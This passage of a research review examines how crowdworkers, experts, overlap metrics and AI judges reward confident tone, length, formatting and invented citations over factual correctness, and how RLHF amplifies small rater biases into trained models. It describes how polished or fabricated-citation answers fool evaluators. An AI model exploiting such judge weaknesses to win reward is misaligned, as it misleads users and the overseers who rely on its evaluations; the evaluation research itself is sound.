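| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowdworkers reported the most factual errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones, the reverse of the true order. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The crowdworkers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of it for assertive ones.

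The pattern is more certain than the exact rates. The 300 checked answers covered five conditions, including two that varied the complexity of the language, so each of the researchers' rates depends on a small number of errors. The researchers also knew what they were testing. Some of the gap between them and the crowdworkers probably comes from counting only the most common verdict among several raters, since an error that one rater in four noticed would not be counted. But that method applied to cautious and assertive answers alike, so it does not explain why the crowdworkers' order was reversed.

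Tone affected how the crowdworkers judged the facts themselves. A simple preference for polish cannot explain this result, because the question was whether the facts were wrong, not which answer was better. Either the crowdworkers relied on tone instead of checking, or a good general impression made them less suspicious.

The effect came from confident tone, not from good grammar. In an earlier round of the study, only about 1% of answers contained grammar or spelling mistakes, too few to measure their effect, so Hosking and colleagues left such mistakes out of this test. Complex language did not have the same effect as assertiveness. Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 5.1% of the answers in simple language and 4.4% of those in complex language. This small difference was in the same direction as the one between the researchers' rates, which were 25.0% and 18.6%.

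Length can also make an answer seem more correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) asked people how likely a model's answers to difficult questions were to be correct. In one experiment, 179 participants saw answers with a long explanation, a short one or none, and with wording that ranged from "I am sure" to "I am not sure". For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. The researchers fixed the answer to each question in advance, so a longer explanation did not make it more likely to be right.

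Steyvers and colleagues found that participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The measure of this ability was the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer would get a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means guessing. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

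These participants mostly could not detect the errors. In the multiple-choice part, they gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Participants seem to have relied on length because they lacked the knowledge to judge the answers, as one would expect from research on processing fluency.

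Relying on a confident tone can help when the tone reflects how likely the model is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues found that the models' internal probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers fairly well, with scores between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. When they analysed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's judgements were closer to the truth. So participants understood "I am not sure" correctly and used it well when it was informative. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, a hidden instruction had set the tone, so the tone gave little indication of whether the model was likely to be right.

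### What a factual error costs in an overall score

Developers often ask raters for a single overall verdict, which leaves open how much the rater cared about each quality. Hosking and colleagues tried to work this out from 900 answers, some by four models and some written by people. One group of crowdworkers marked each answer for ten types of error:

- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- claims to be a person or to do things a chatbot cannot do
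- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format
- irrelevance
- factual error
- misrepresentation of the request
- self-contradiction

A different group rated the overall quality from 1 to 5, by whatever criteria they thought important.

The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the overall score from the errors:

predicted score = score without errors − *w*₁ × (refusal) − *w*₂ × (factual error) − …

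Each bracket is 1 if the error is present and 0 if it is not, so each weight is the number of points by which that error lowers the score. Lasso regression, the fitting method, shrinks the weights and sets those that explain too little to zero. Six of the ten error types kept a nonzero weight. Refusals lowered scores the most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered them much less. Bad grammar was so rare that its weight was zero, but that doesn't mean raters would ignore it.

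Factual errors may have a low weight because raters noticed them and didn't mind much, or because raters missed them. The method also tends to underestimate how much factual errors lower scores, because crowdworkers marked the errors. If crowdworkers overlook most false answers, as they did in the test of assertiveness, then many answers marked "no factual error" are also false. Answers with and without a marked error will then have similar scores, even if raters penalize every error they see.

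Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, avoided this problem by planting the errors. They chose 40 general questions that need no special expertise, had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each, and edited these by hand where necessary. The versions were about 100 or 50 words long. Some contained factual errors, and others had the spelling or grammar mistakes of an English learner. One answer with major factual errors, about coping with stress, recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

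Wu and Aji had 377 crowdworkers judge the 5,280 possible comparisons. Twenty people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, whom Wu and Aji call experts, attended two training sessions and judged a sample of 200 comparisons. GPT-4 and an early Claude model also served as judges.

Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Every version starts at 1000 and gains points when it wins. If one version leads another by *d* points, its expected share of wins is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a version with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the time.

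| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Spelling mistakes, facts correct | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 |
| Grammar mistakes, facts correct | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |
| Correct but only about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |

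The experts' ratings imply that an ungrammatical answer would beat one with several major factual errors 78% of the time. GPT-4's ratings imply that the factually wrong answer would win 63% of the time. The crowdworkers' ratings imply close to even odds.

Wu and Aji conclude that judges treat factual errors more leniently than bad grammar or brevity. This fits the crowdworkers, who rated long answers with several major errors above short correct ones, better than the experts, who ranked answers with major errors last among the long answers. But the crowdworkers' ratings all lay between 921 and 1091, a narrow range that careless or random choices would also produce. The crowdworkers' agreement with the experts was barely better than chance. These results are good evidence that the crowdworkers failed to penalize errors, but much weaker evidence that they were attracted to polish.

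GPT-4 sometimes noticed factual errors but gave them too little weight. In some of its written explanations, it pointed out mistakes in a long answer and still preferred that answer to a short correct one. The prompt had asked the AI judges to consider the level of detail, which may have encouraged this. When two answers differed in length, GPT-4 chose the longer one 68% of the time, compared with 57% for crowdworkers and 52% for experts. The Claude model also ranked the factually wrong answers above the ungrammatical ones. Both AI judges were 2023 models that have since been replaced by much stronger ones.

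Style may also raise the ratings of a whole system. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained smaller open models on ChatGPT's answers. About 70 crowdworkers compared these models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's own, without knowing which were which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

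The imitation had worked much better for style than for knowledge. An AI judge found an authoritative tone in 57% of the model's answers before the training and in 98% afterwards. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model did too 13% of the time before the training and 81% afterwards. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. One imitation answer about machine learning had the same confident, well-organized form as ChatGPT's, but its content was completely wrong.

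Gudibande and colleagues conclude that the crowdworkers missed factual errors because the style was convincing. This is plausible, but the study did not count the errors in the answers that the crowdworkers compared. The prompts for those answers also differed from the test questions, and the training had made the models better, since the original ones often failed to follow instructions. The crowdworkers also rated imitations built on larger models more highly, so their ratings did reflect ability to some extent.

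Hosking and colleagues also found that raters' scores for overall quality correlated with their ratings of assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). Raters may reward assertiveness, but good answers may also seem more assertive. Among answers of similar rated quality, those by Llama 2 were more assertive than those by the other models. Llama 2 was the only model in the comparison known to be trained with RLHF on a large amount of preference data. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, since the models differed in other ways as well. Cohere's Command 52B was the least assertive model for its quality, which shows that an answer can be rated highly without sounding especially sure of itself.

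### Halo effects in separate ratings

An overall score mixes several qualities. Asking raters to score each quality separately works only if they can judge one without being influenced by the others.

Hosking and colleagues showed raters pairs of answers, and in some pairs one answer came from the same model but had been written for a different request. Such an answer is irrelevant, but its facts are no more likely to be false, and raters had instructions to judge factuality regardless of the request. Raters correctly marked the misplaced answers down for relevance and gave them a lower overall score more than 97% of the time. They did not report more repetition or bad formatting in these answers, but they did report more factual errors and self-contradictions, although neither depends on the request.

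Raters judged irrelevant answers to be less true, which is the clearest sign of a halo effect in these experiments because neither a preference for polish nor missing knowledge explains it. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an early impression of the whole answer that influences how they judge each type of error. The effect was limited to some qualities, perhaps because repetition is easy to see and a factual error takes work to confirm.

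Wu and Aji asked their judges to compare answers separately for accuracy, helpfulness and language. When GPT-4 judged accuracy alone, it reversed its worst earlier mistake and rated ungrammatical answers above answers with several major factual errors, by 1018 to 794. Asking about all three qualities in a single prompt worked less well. With that prompt, GPT-4 rated a long answer with one minor error as more accurate than a short answer with none, by 1221 to 1146. With separate prompts, it rated the short correct answer higher, by 1158 to 1120. Sunkavalli's experiment with student essays had similar results.

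Asking about accuracy separately did little to improve the crowdworkers' judgments. On accuracy alone, they rated the correct long answers at 1056, the long answers with several major errors at 1030, and the correct short answers at 963, so length still affected their ratings more than errors did. A separate question can keep a rater's impression of one quality from influencing the rating of another, but it cannot help a rater who has not found the errors.

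The experts rated correct but ungrammatical answers at 1076 for accuracy, compared with 1180 for answers without any planted flaws. They also rated answers with major factual errors at 1010 for language, compared with 1109 for correct answers. This looks like a halo effect in both directions. However, each version appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, so differences of around 100 points could be due to chance.

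A rater's verdict can depend on the form of the question, even when no errors have been planted in the answers. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 trained students judge the same pairs of answers both by scoring each answer and by choosing between them. The two methods gave the same result, counting ties, in only 60% of cases. Hosking and colleagues found that raters who had just checked an answer for errors gave overall scores that depended more on those errors. An evaluator can therefore probably get raters to give accuracy more weight by drawing their attention to errors first.

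### Expertise, time and tools

Raters do better when they can check an answer. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with answers people posted on Stack Overflow. Twelve programmers judged 56 pairs in which both answers had the same visual format. They could run the code, search the web and read documentation, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT.

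The programmers preferred the human answer 65% of the time and rated human answers more correct, at 4.41 against 3.21 for ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's answers often had features that Stack Overflow users like, such as step-by-step instructions, several solutions and a positive tone. In interviews, ten of the twelve said correctness was a main reason for their preferences. These results count against the idea that people simply choose whichever answer sounds best.

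The programmers still failed to recognize 39% of the incorrect answers, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were incorrect. The second figure depends on how many of ChatGPT's answers in the test were wrong, so it does not by itself show that the programmers were drawn to wrong answers. Kabir and colleagues found errors in 52% of a larger sample of 517 answers by the same version, GPT-3.5.

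When asked why they had missed errors, seven of the twelve programmers mentioned ChatGPT's logical explanations and its thorough, easy-to-read solutions. These reasons fit both processing fluency and a halo effect. But people may not know what influenced them, and the experiment did not vary the style of ChatGPT's answers, so it cannot show that style caused the mistakes. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between knowledge of a topic and missed errors.

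In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who considered themselves knowledgeable were not reliably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For answers by GPT-3.5, those with higher self-rated expertise scored 0.600 and the others 0.579, a difference that could easily be chance. The experts in Wu and Aji's test clearly outperformed the crowdworkers, but the questions needed no special knowledge, so their advantage may have come from training, education or care.

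Time may also have played a part. Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers 60 pence to check a pair of answers for at least seven types of error. Median pay was over £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair. Wu and Aji's experts took about two minutes to compare two short answers, while their crowdworkers could submit a verdict after 20 seconds. The programmers had about four minutes per pair and could test the code. None of these experiments varied the time given to the same raters, so the separate effects of time, tools and training remain unknown.

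Even with tools, the programmers often missed errors when checking an answer required running code in a full programming environment or reading long documentation, and they then underestimated how wrong the answer was.

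## How automatic metrics and AI judges respond to polish

Programs now do much of the scoring that people used to do, so the second premise, that judges overweight polish or miss errors in polished text, has to hold for programs too. Overlap metrics, the simplest of these programs, don't reward polish, but they miss errors because they give a word that reverses a text's meaning no more weight than any other word.

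### Word overlap and faithfulness

Suppose the reference summary is "Zac Goldsmith will run for mayor of London after winning the party vote." Changing the name to Boris Johnson makes the summary false, but it still shares 11 of the reference's 13 words and 10 of its 12 adjacent word pairs. A correct summary, "Tories pick Goldsmith as their candidate for City Hall," shares only two words and no pairs. ROUGE-1, which divides twice the number of shared words by the total number of words in both texts, gives the false summary 85 out of 100 and the correct one 18. Dropping a negation lowers the score even less, since the missing "not" in the medicine leaflet was one word in eight.

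Real summaries produce similar results. One system wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London", which gets his party, his first name and the event wrong. The summary scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1, above the 38.4 average of the best system in the study by Maynez and colleagues.

They also measured how well several automatic scores agreed with their annotators. BERTScore works like an overlap metric but compares words by the numerical representations that a language model gives them in context, so that synonyms can match. The question-answering score uses software to write questions from the summary, then checks whether the article gives the same answers. The entailment score is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the article implies the summary. These are the rank correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order:

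| Automatic score | With human judgements of faithfulness | With human judgements of factuality |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (single words) | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| ROUGE-2 (word pairs) | 0.162 | 0.095 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared sequence) | 0.162 | 0.113 |
| BERTScore | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| Question answering | 0.044 | 0.027 |
| Entailment | 0.431 | 0.264 |

The figures for ROUGE and BERTScore might be higher on data with more faithful reference summaries. The question-answering score failed for a different reason. In one summary with a marked hallucination, an actor said he was "locked in a caravan". The software generated a question about who had said this, and the answer found in the article matched the one in the summary. The summary passed because the question did not test the hallucinated part.

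Entailment did best, although the classifier was trained on pairs of single sentences, not on articles and summaries. Maynez and colleagues point out that a system can get a high entailment score by copying the article's first sentence, which the article always implies.

### Copying as a shortcut

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, tested whether trained faithfulness metrics rely on copying in this way. They call a feature of the text a *spurious correlate* if it correlates with human scores in the evaluation data but not in a carefully constructed test set. A metric is spuriously correlated with that feature if two conditions hold:

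1. The metric correlates highly with human scores in the evaluation data but not in the test set.
2. The metric still correlates with the feature in the test set.

Their example is a set of dialogue responses, each either professional writing or ungrammatical nonsense. A simple grammar checker would do very well on this set but would be little use for choosing between two grammatical responses.

For summaries, they studied *density*, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from the article. Copied text is usually faithful, but density cannot distinguish a faithful summary from an unfaithful one that copies just as much. They tested two metrics, FactCC, which was trained on artificially altered sentences, and DAE, which was trained on human annotations of words and the grammatical links between them. They had human ratings for 16 systems that summarized news from CNN and the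 Daily Mail.

FactCC scores correlated at 0.36 with human ratings of faithfulness and at 0.59 with density. For DAE, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.76. Density agreed with the human ratings about as well as DAE did, and significantly better than FactCC did.

Durmus and colleagues then checked how often each metric gave the more faithful of two systems the higher score. They repeated the test on the "abstractive faithful" systems, which had an average human rating above 4.5 out of 5 and a density below 30. The best systems of the time belonged to this group.

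| Metric | Correct choices, all pairs of systems | Correct choices, abstractive faithful systems only |
|---|---|---|
| Density alone | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC's training data, newer network | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| The same, trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

In the abstractive faithful group, the metrics did worse than chance, which a good overall figure can hide. Suppose that eight of 16 systems copy a lot, the other eight copy little, and every heavy copier is more faithful than every light one. Of the 120 possible pairs, 64 contain one system of each type. A metric that measures only copying ranks all 64 correctly. If it also ranks half of the other 56 correctly, as expected by chance, its accuracy is 92 out of 120, or 77%, even though it can't help a developer choose between two good abstractive systems.

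The correlations do not prove that the metrics relied on copying, but the last two rows of the table are better evidence. Durmus and colleagues added a component that predicted density from the network's internal representation of the summary, then trained the network to make that prediction harder while still predicting faithfulness. This reduced the correlation with density to 0.28 and raised accuracy among the abstractive faithful systems from 27.7% to 59.2%. The higher accuracy is still not far above chance, and it rests on few pairs because the subset has only 16 systems.

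The shortcut in this case was copying, not fluency, so even an awkward patchwork of copied phrases would have benefited. The same paper's results on dialogue metrics are more relevant to polish. Durmus and colleagues compared these metrics with the length of a response and with its *perplexity*, which is low when a language model finds the text easy to predict. On one of three dialogue collections, a simple combination of length and perplexity matched human ratings better than any trained metric. On the other two, the best simple measure did about as well as the best trained metric. On PersonaChat, one metric, USL-H, correlated at 0.50 with human ratings and at 0.51 with length. Durmus and colleagues did not retrain the dialogue metrics to ignore these features, so it is less clear that the metrics depended on them.

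### Length and style in early AI judges

An AI judge can in principle notice a wrong name or a missing "not". *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But a judge that shared people's biases would also agree with them often.

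Zheng and colleagues tested for a bias towards length with 23 answers that contained numbered lists. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information and put the new items in front of the old ones, so a list of five items became ten that made every point twice. As judges, GPT-3.5 and the first Claude model each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did in 2.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, asked AI judges to compare answers on five qualities and then overall. Averaged over four judges, the correlation between a model's overall score and its score for each quality was:

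- 0.999 for style
- 0.963 for completeness
- 0.881 for correctness
- 0.727 for safety
- 0.114 for conciseness

A correlation of 0.999 suggests that the judges hardly separated style from their overall verdict on an answer. Style may have determined the verdict, or the verdict may have influenced the style scores through a halo effect. So the order of the list does not show how much weight each quality had.

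In a second experiment, Feuer and colleagues altered the answers of the best-scoring model and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in every answer, for example from "always" to "never", lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers as much as possible lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in a sarcastic tone by 96%.

This comparison is uneven, because changing one fact leaves most of an answer intact, while changing the tone affects every sentence. A developer might also have good reason to penalize an assistant that insults its users. Still, 13% is a small loss for answers that all get an important point wrong. GPT-4o mini may have missed the errors, or detected them and given them little weight, as GPT-4 sometimes did in Wu and Aji's test.

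Feuer and colleagues also compared rankings of eight leading models. Scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark with an AI judge, correlated at 0.81 with people's votes on the website Chatbot Arena, but only at 0.51 and 0.40 with two benchmarks whose questions have known answers. People's votes correlated with those two benchmarks at 0.65 and 0.68. These figures are rough because they cover only eight models, but they suggest that AI judges can match human preferences fairly well without measuring knowledge equally well.

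### Polish against correctness in newer judges

Newer AI judges still favor formatted answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) asked five models to compare pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown, a markup for headings and bullet points. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred Markdown minus the share in which it preferred prose. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while every model except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time.

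The judges differed more on length. Llama and the two Gemini models tended to prefer answers padded to almost three times the original length, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version. When the shorter answer was missing real content, all five usually preferred the complete one.

Since the answers in Soumik's formatting test had the same content, even a tiny weight on layout could decide the verdict. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, ran a harder test in which the wrong answer had the polish and the correct one was plain, or hesitant in the test of tone. These are the percentages of 500 pairs in which each judge chose the correct answer:

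| Polish of the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident tone | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Professional formatting | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| Greater length | 94.0% | 95.0% | 76.4% |
| Invented citations and scholarly jargon | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |

A confident tone misled the crowdworkers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues but had little effect on Claude Opus 4.6. Invented citations remained a serious problem for all three judges. Yin and colleagues do not report how often the judges were right without the added polish, so the judges may have made some mistakes because they didn't know the answer. That is unlikely to explain the difference between the effects of tone and citations, because both sets of questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

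A citation also differs from other polish because it looks like evidence, and a judge that cannot look it up has some reason to give it weight. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed human judges as well as AI ones.

A plausible explanation can also lead judges to accept a wrong answer. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. The judges saw the picture but no reference answer. On average, they rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when no explanation was given, but only 29.7% when the same answers came with an ordinary justification.

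The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. Cai and colleagues measured how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones separately from how readily it accepts answers. On average, explanations made the judges accept answers more readily, with no clear change in their ability to tell right from wrong. As with the summarization metrics, an average hid the failure. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points because the judges accepted more correct answers, which made up for most of their extra mistakes.

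The effect came from the content of the explanations. Empty text formatted as an explanation made judges slightly less willing to accept an answer, and explanations with more persuasive rhetoric were no more misleading than plain ones. Ignorance alone doesn't explain the errors either. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when given a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when given the empty text.

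Adding explanations to wrong answers lowered rejection rates most in the open models, by about 20 percentage points. GPT-5.4's rejection rate fell from 35.4% to 27.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they came with explanations, though Luna rejected fewer on a separate set of questions.

### Reasoning, warnings and tools

Letting a judge reason before its verdict usually helps. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders. It called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 cases, although it could solve at least one of the problems when asked separately. With step-by-step reasoning, it failed in 6 cases. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared models with their "thinking" mode on and off, and measured how often a verdict stayed the same when the experimenters introduced a possible source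 of bias. Thinking improved consistency for every bias tested. Consistency without thinking was lowest for length, at about 74%. For the other biases, thinking raised it from 83–91% to 91–94%.

Reasoning alone does not remove the bias, since the three judges tested by Yin and colleagues already used their normal reasoning. A warning in the prompt about invented citations raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on that bias from 78.8% to 90.6%, and Gemma's from 51.0% to 74.8%. Warnings about length or formatting made little difference. For length, having the judge criticize its first verdict and then decide again worked better, raising Gemma's accuracy from 76.4% to 91.6%.

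Self-criticism corrected only 28 of the 106 verdicts that Claude Opus 4.6 got wrong in the citation test, while the warning corrected 62. In its critique, the model typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still labeled the verdict unbiased because the wrong answer was relevant to the question. These judges had the information they needed but gave it too little weight. In the tests with pictures, telling judges to be cautious or to solve the question first gave limited protection that varied by model.

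A judge with search or other tools can check claims, but it may find the right evidence and still give the wrong verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that had to check whether an AI agent had moved a database correctly. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived but still failed the agent because of a false note, supposedly from an expert. It gave a score of 0.70, compared with 0.99 without the note. This is only one example, and it concerns deference to an opinion rather than polish.

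### Reference answers and legal grading

A reference gives the judge something to check an answer against. In the maths test by Zheng and colleagues, a reference solution reduced GPT-4's failures from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20. In several studies of legal answers, judging with a reference worked well in some settings and badly in others.

The worst result comes from *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025), which tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, the body that decides disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment in a practical case. The official examining committee graded the three judgments, and so did GPT-4o, which had the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis.

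| Writer of the judgment | Substance, committee (of 90) | Substance, GPT-4o (of 90) | Language, committee (of 10) | Language, GPT-4o (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 80 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 82 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik 2.6, a smaller Polish model | 5 | 77 | 3 | 8 |

For the use of legal provisions, the committee gave all three texts 0 points out of 30, while GPT-4o gave each 28. The committee's members admitted that the texts had at first looked legally valid to them too, and one said GPT-4.1's judgment "looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

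GPT-4o gave Bielik's text 85 points in total, although the committee found it barely intelligible and short of legal terms. This counts against the explanation that good legal prose earned the high scores. GPT-4o seems to have scored anything that resembled a judgment generously. With three texts and one judge, which was not the newest model even then, the study cannot separate the effect of polish from general leniency.

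Other legal studies found AI judges that were too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI judge given the official answer to each question agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time. It accepted only about 3% of the answers that the raters considered wrong, but rejected 15% of those they considered right. Some of the rejected answers were accurate but not specific enough for the judge.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with 737 questions that required written answers. One AI judge broke each expert reference answer into separate ideas and checked a sample of the models' answers against them. It ranked the models much as a legal expert did, with a correlation of 0.88, but its scores were about half a point lower on a five-point scale. The expert team rated 41.8% of the answers useful to a practising lawyer, while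 the judge rated 8.8% useful.

The questions and instructions also differed, so we can't tell from these studies why GPT-4o was so lenient in Poland. One plausible reason is that making a full judgment leaves more room for a general impression than grading short answers or ticking off a list of ideas.

Manrique and colleagues also scored all 11,055 answers for relevancy, meaning how directly an answer addresses the question, whether or not it is right. Across individual answers, relevancy correlated with correctness at only 0.08. A low correlation is partly to be expected, since nearly all the answers were relevant and the scores varied little. Still, a developer who used relevancy as a substitute for correctness would learn almost nothing about which answers were right. Across the 15 models, the correlation was −0.46, which could be chance with so few models.

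Length was more informative. Models that wrote longer answers were usually more correct (0.78), apparently because longer answers contained more of the points in the reference. A judge that ignored length altogether would lose some evidence of correctness on questions like these.

References have other limits. Judges without a reference tend to accept too many wrong answers, according to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), but judges that rely only on a reference mark down correct answers that it omits. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often don't follow a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training. The experimenters had swapped in false references, so the failure may be rarer in normal use, but it could matter when a law has changed since the judge was trained.

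A reference answer also cannot settle a question of values that the grading rules leave open. For *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave 26 AI judges and three examiners the same 15 essays from a mock Thai bar exam, with the same grading rules and model answers. Where the rules were clear, the examiners and AI judges largely agreed. On one question, some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the rules did not specify how many points to deduct for this. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Twenty-two of the AI judges scored in or near the lenient range, and none scored consistently in the strict one.

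## How judges' preferences become a training signal

Verdicts that favour polish do limited harm if a developer uses them only to compare finished systems. If the developer trains a model on them, the model changes to win more favourable verdicts. The third premise, that training optimizes for judges' verdicts, is true of RLHF by design. The open questions are how far a small preference among raters can shift the trained model, and which features of an answer a reward model learns to score.

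### From comparisons to probabilities

The score that a reward model gives an answer is called its reward, written *r*. The Bradley-Terry model turns two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(*r*(A) − *r*(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time, while an answer with a one-point lead wins 73% of the time and one with a two-point lead wins 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Only differences count, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a request changes nothing. The formula also does not include the raters' reasons, so a win for better facts counts the same as a win for better layout.

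Training the language model for reward alone could lead to strange text that happens to score well, so the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model:

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the original model)

The KL divergence measures how much the new model's probabilities differ from the original ones, and β sets the price of each unit of difference. The best possible result has an exact formula, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives in this form:

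new probability of an answer = original probability × e^(*r*/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and grows faster when β is small.

When we compare two answers, Z cancels out. If the reward model matches the raters exactly, e^(*r*(A) − *r*(B)) is simply A's wins divided by B's wins, so

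new odds of A against B = old odds × (A's wins / B's wins)^(1/β)

If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and β is 1, the trained model gives the two answers in the same proportions as the raters chose them. If β is 0.1, the ratio between the two answers is the raters' ratio raised to the tenth power. Multiplying all rewards by some number has the same effect as dividing β by that number, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

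Some developers don't use a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. DPO derives an answer's reward from how much training has changed the probability of that answer. It aims for the same optimum as training with a separate reward model, so the raters' preferences have the same influence.

### When raters miss some of the errors

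Take an invented question with two possible answers, one correct but plain and the other wrong but polished. Each rater notices the error with probability *d* and then chooses the correct answer. A rater who misses the error chooses the polished answer 90% of the time. The correct answer therefore wins this share of the comparisons:

*d* + 0.1 × (1 − *d*)

At *d* = 0.4, the share is 0.4 + 0.06, or 46%. The ratio of wins is 46 to 54, or 0.85, and its tenth power is 0.20. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, the trained model gives the wrong one about 83% of the time.

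| Raters who notice the error | Comparisons the correct answer wins | Correct answers after training (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 37% | 0.5% |
| 40% | 46% | 17% |
| 50% | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 64% | 99.7% |

Each answer wins half the comparisons when *d* is about 0.44. Raising *d* from 0.40 to 0.60 shifts the raters' verdicts by 18 percentage points and the trained model's answers by 83, because optimization amplifies the raters' preference on either side of the break-even point. Raters who miss four errors in ten can still train a model that is almost always right, but if they miss seven in ten, the model is almost always wrong.

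The threshold depends on how often raters who miss the error choose the polished answer. If they chose it 60% of the time, *d* would need to exceed 0.17, and if they always chose it, *d* would need to exceed 0.5.

Real raters probably fall on both sides. The programmers with tools recognized most of ChatGPT's incorrect answers, while the crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues missed most factual errors in assertive answers. Neither experiment paired a plain correct answer with a polished wrong one, so the results give only a rough idea of *d*.

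The effect also depends on how accurate the original model was. If it gave the correct answer 90% of the time, training at *d* = 0.4 would lower that to 64% instead of 17%. Real training may also stop well short of the optimum, which would weaken the effect.

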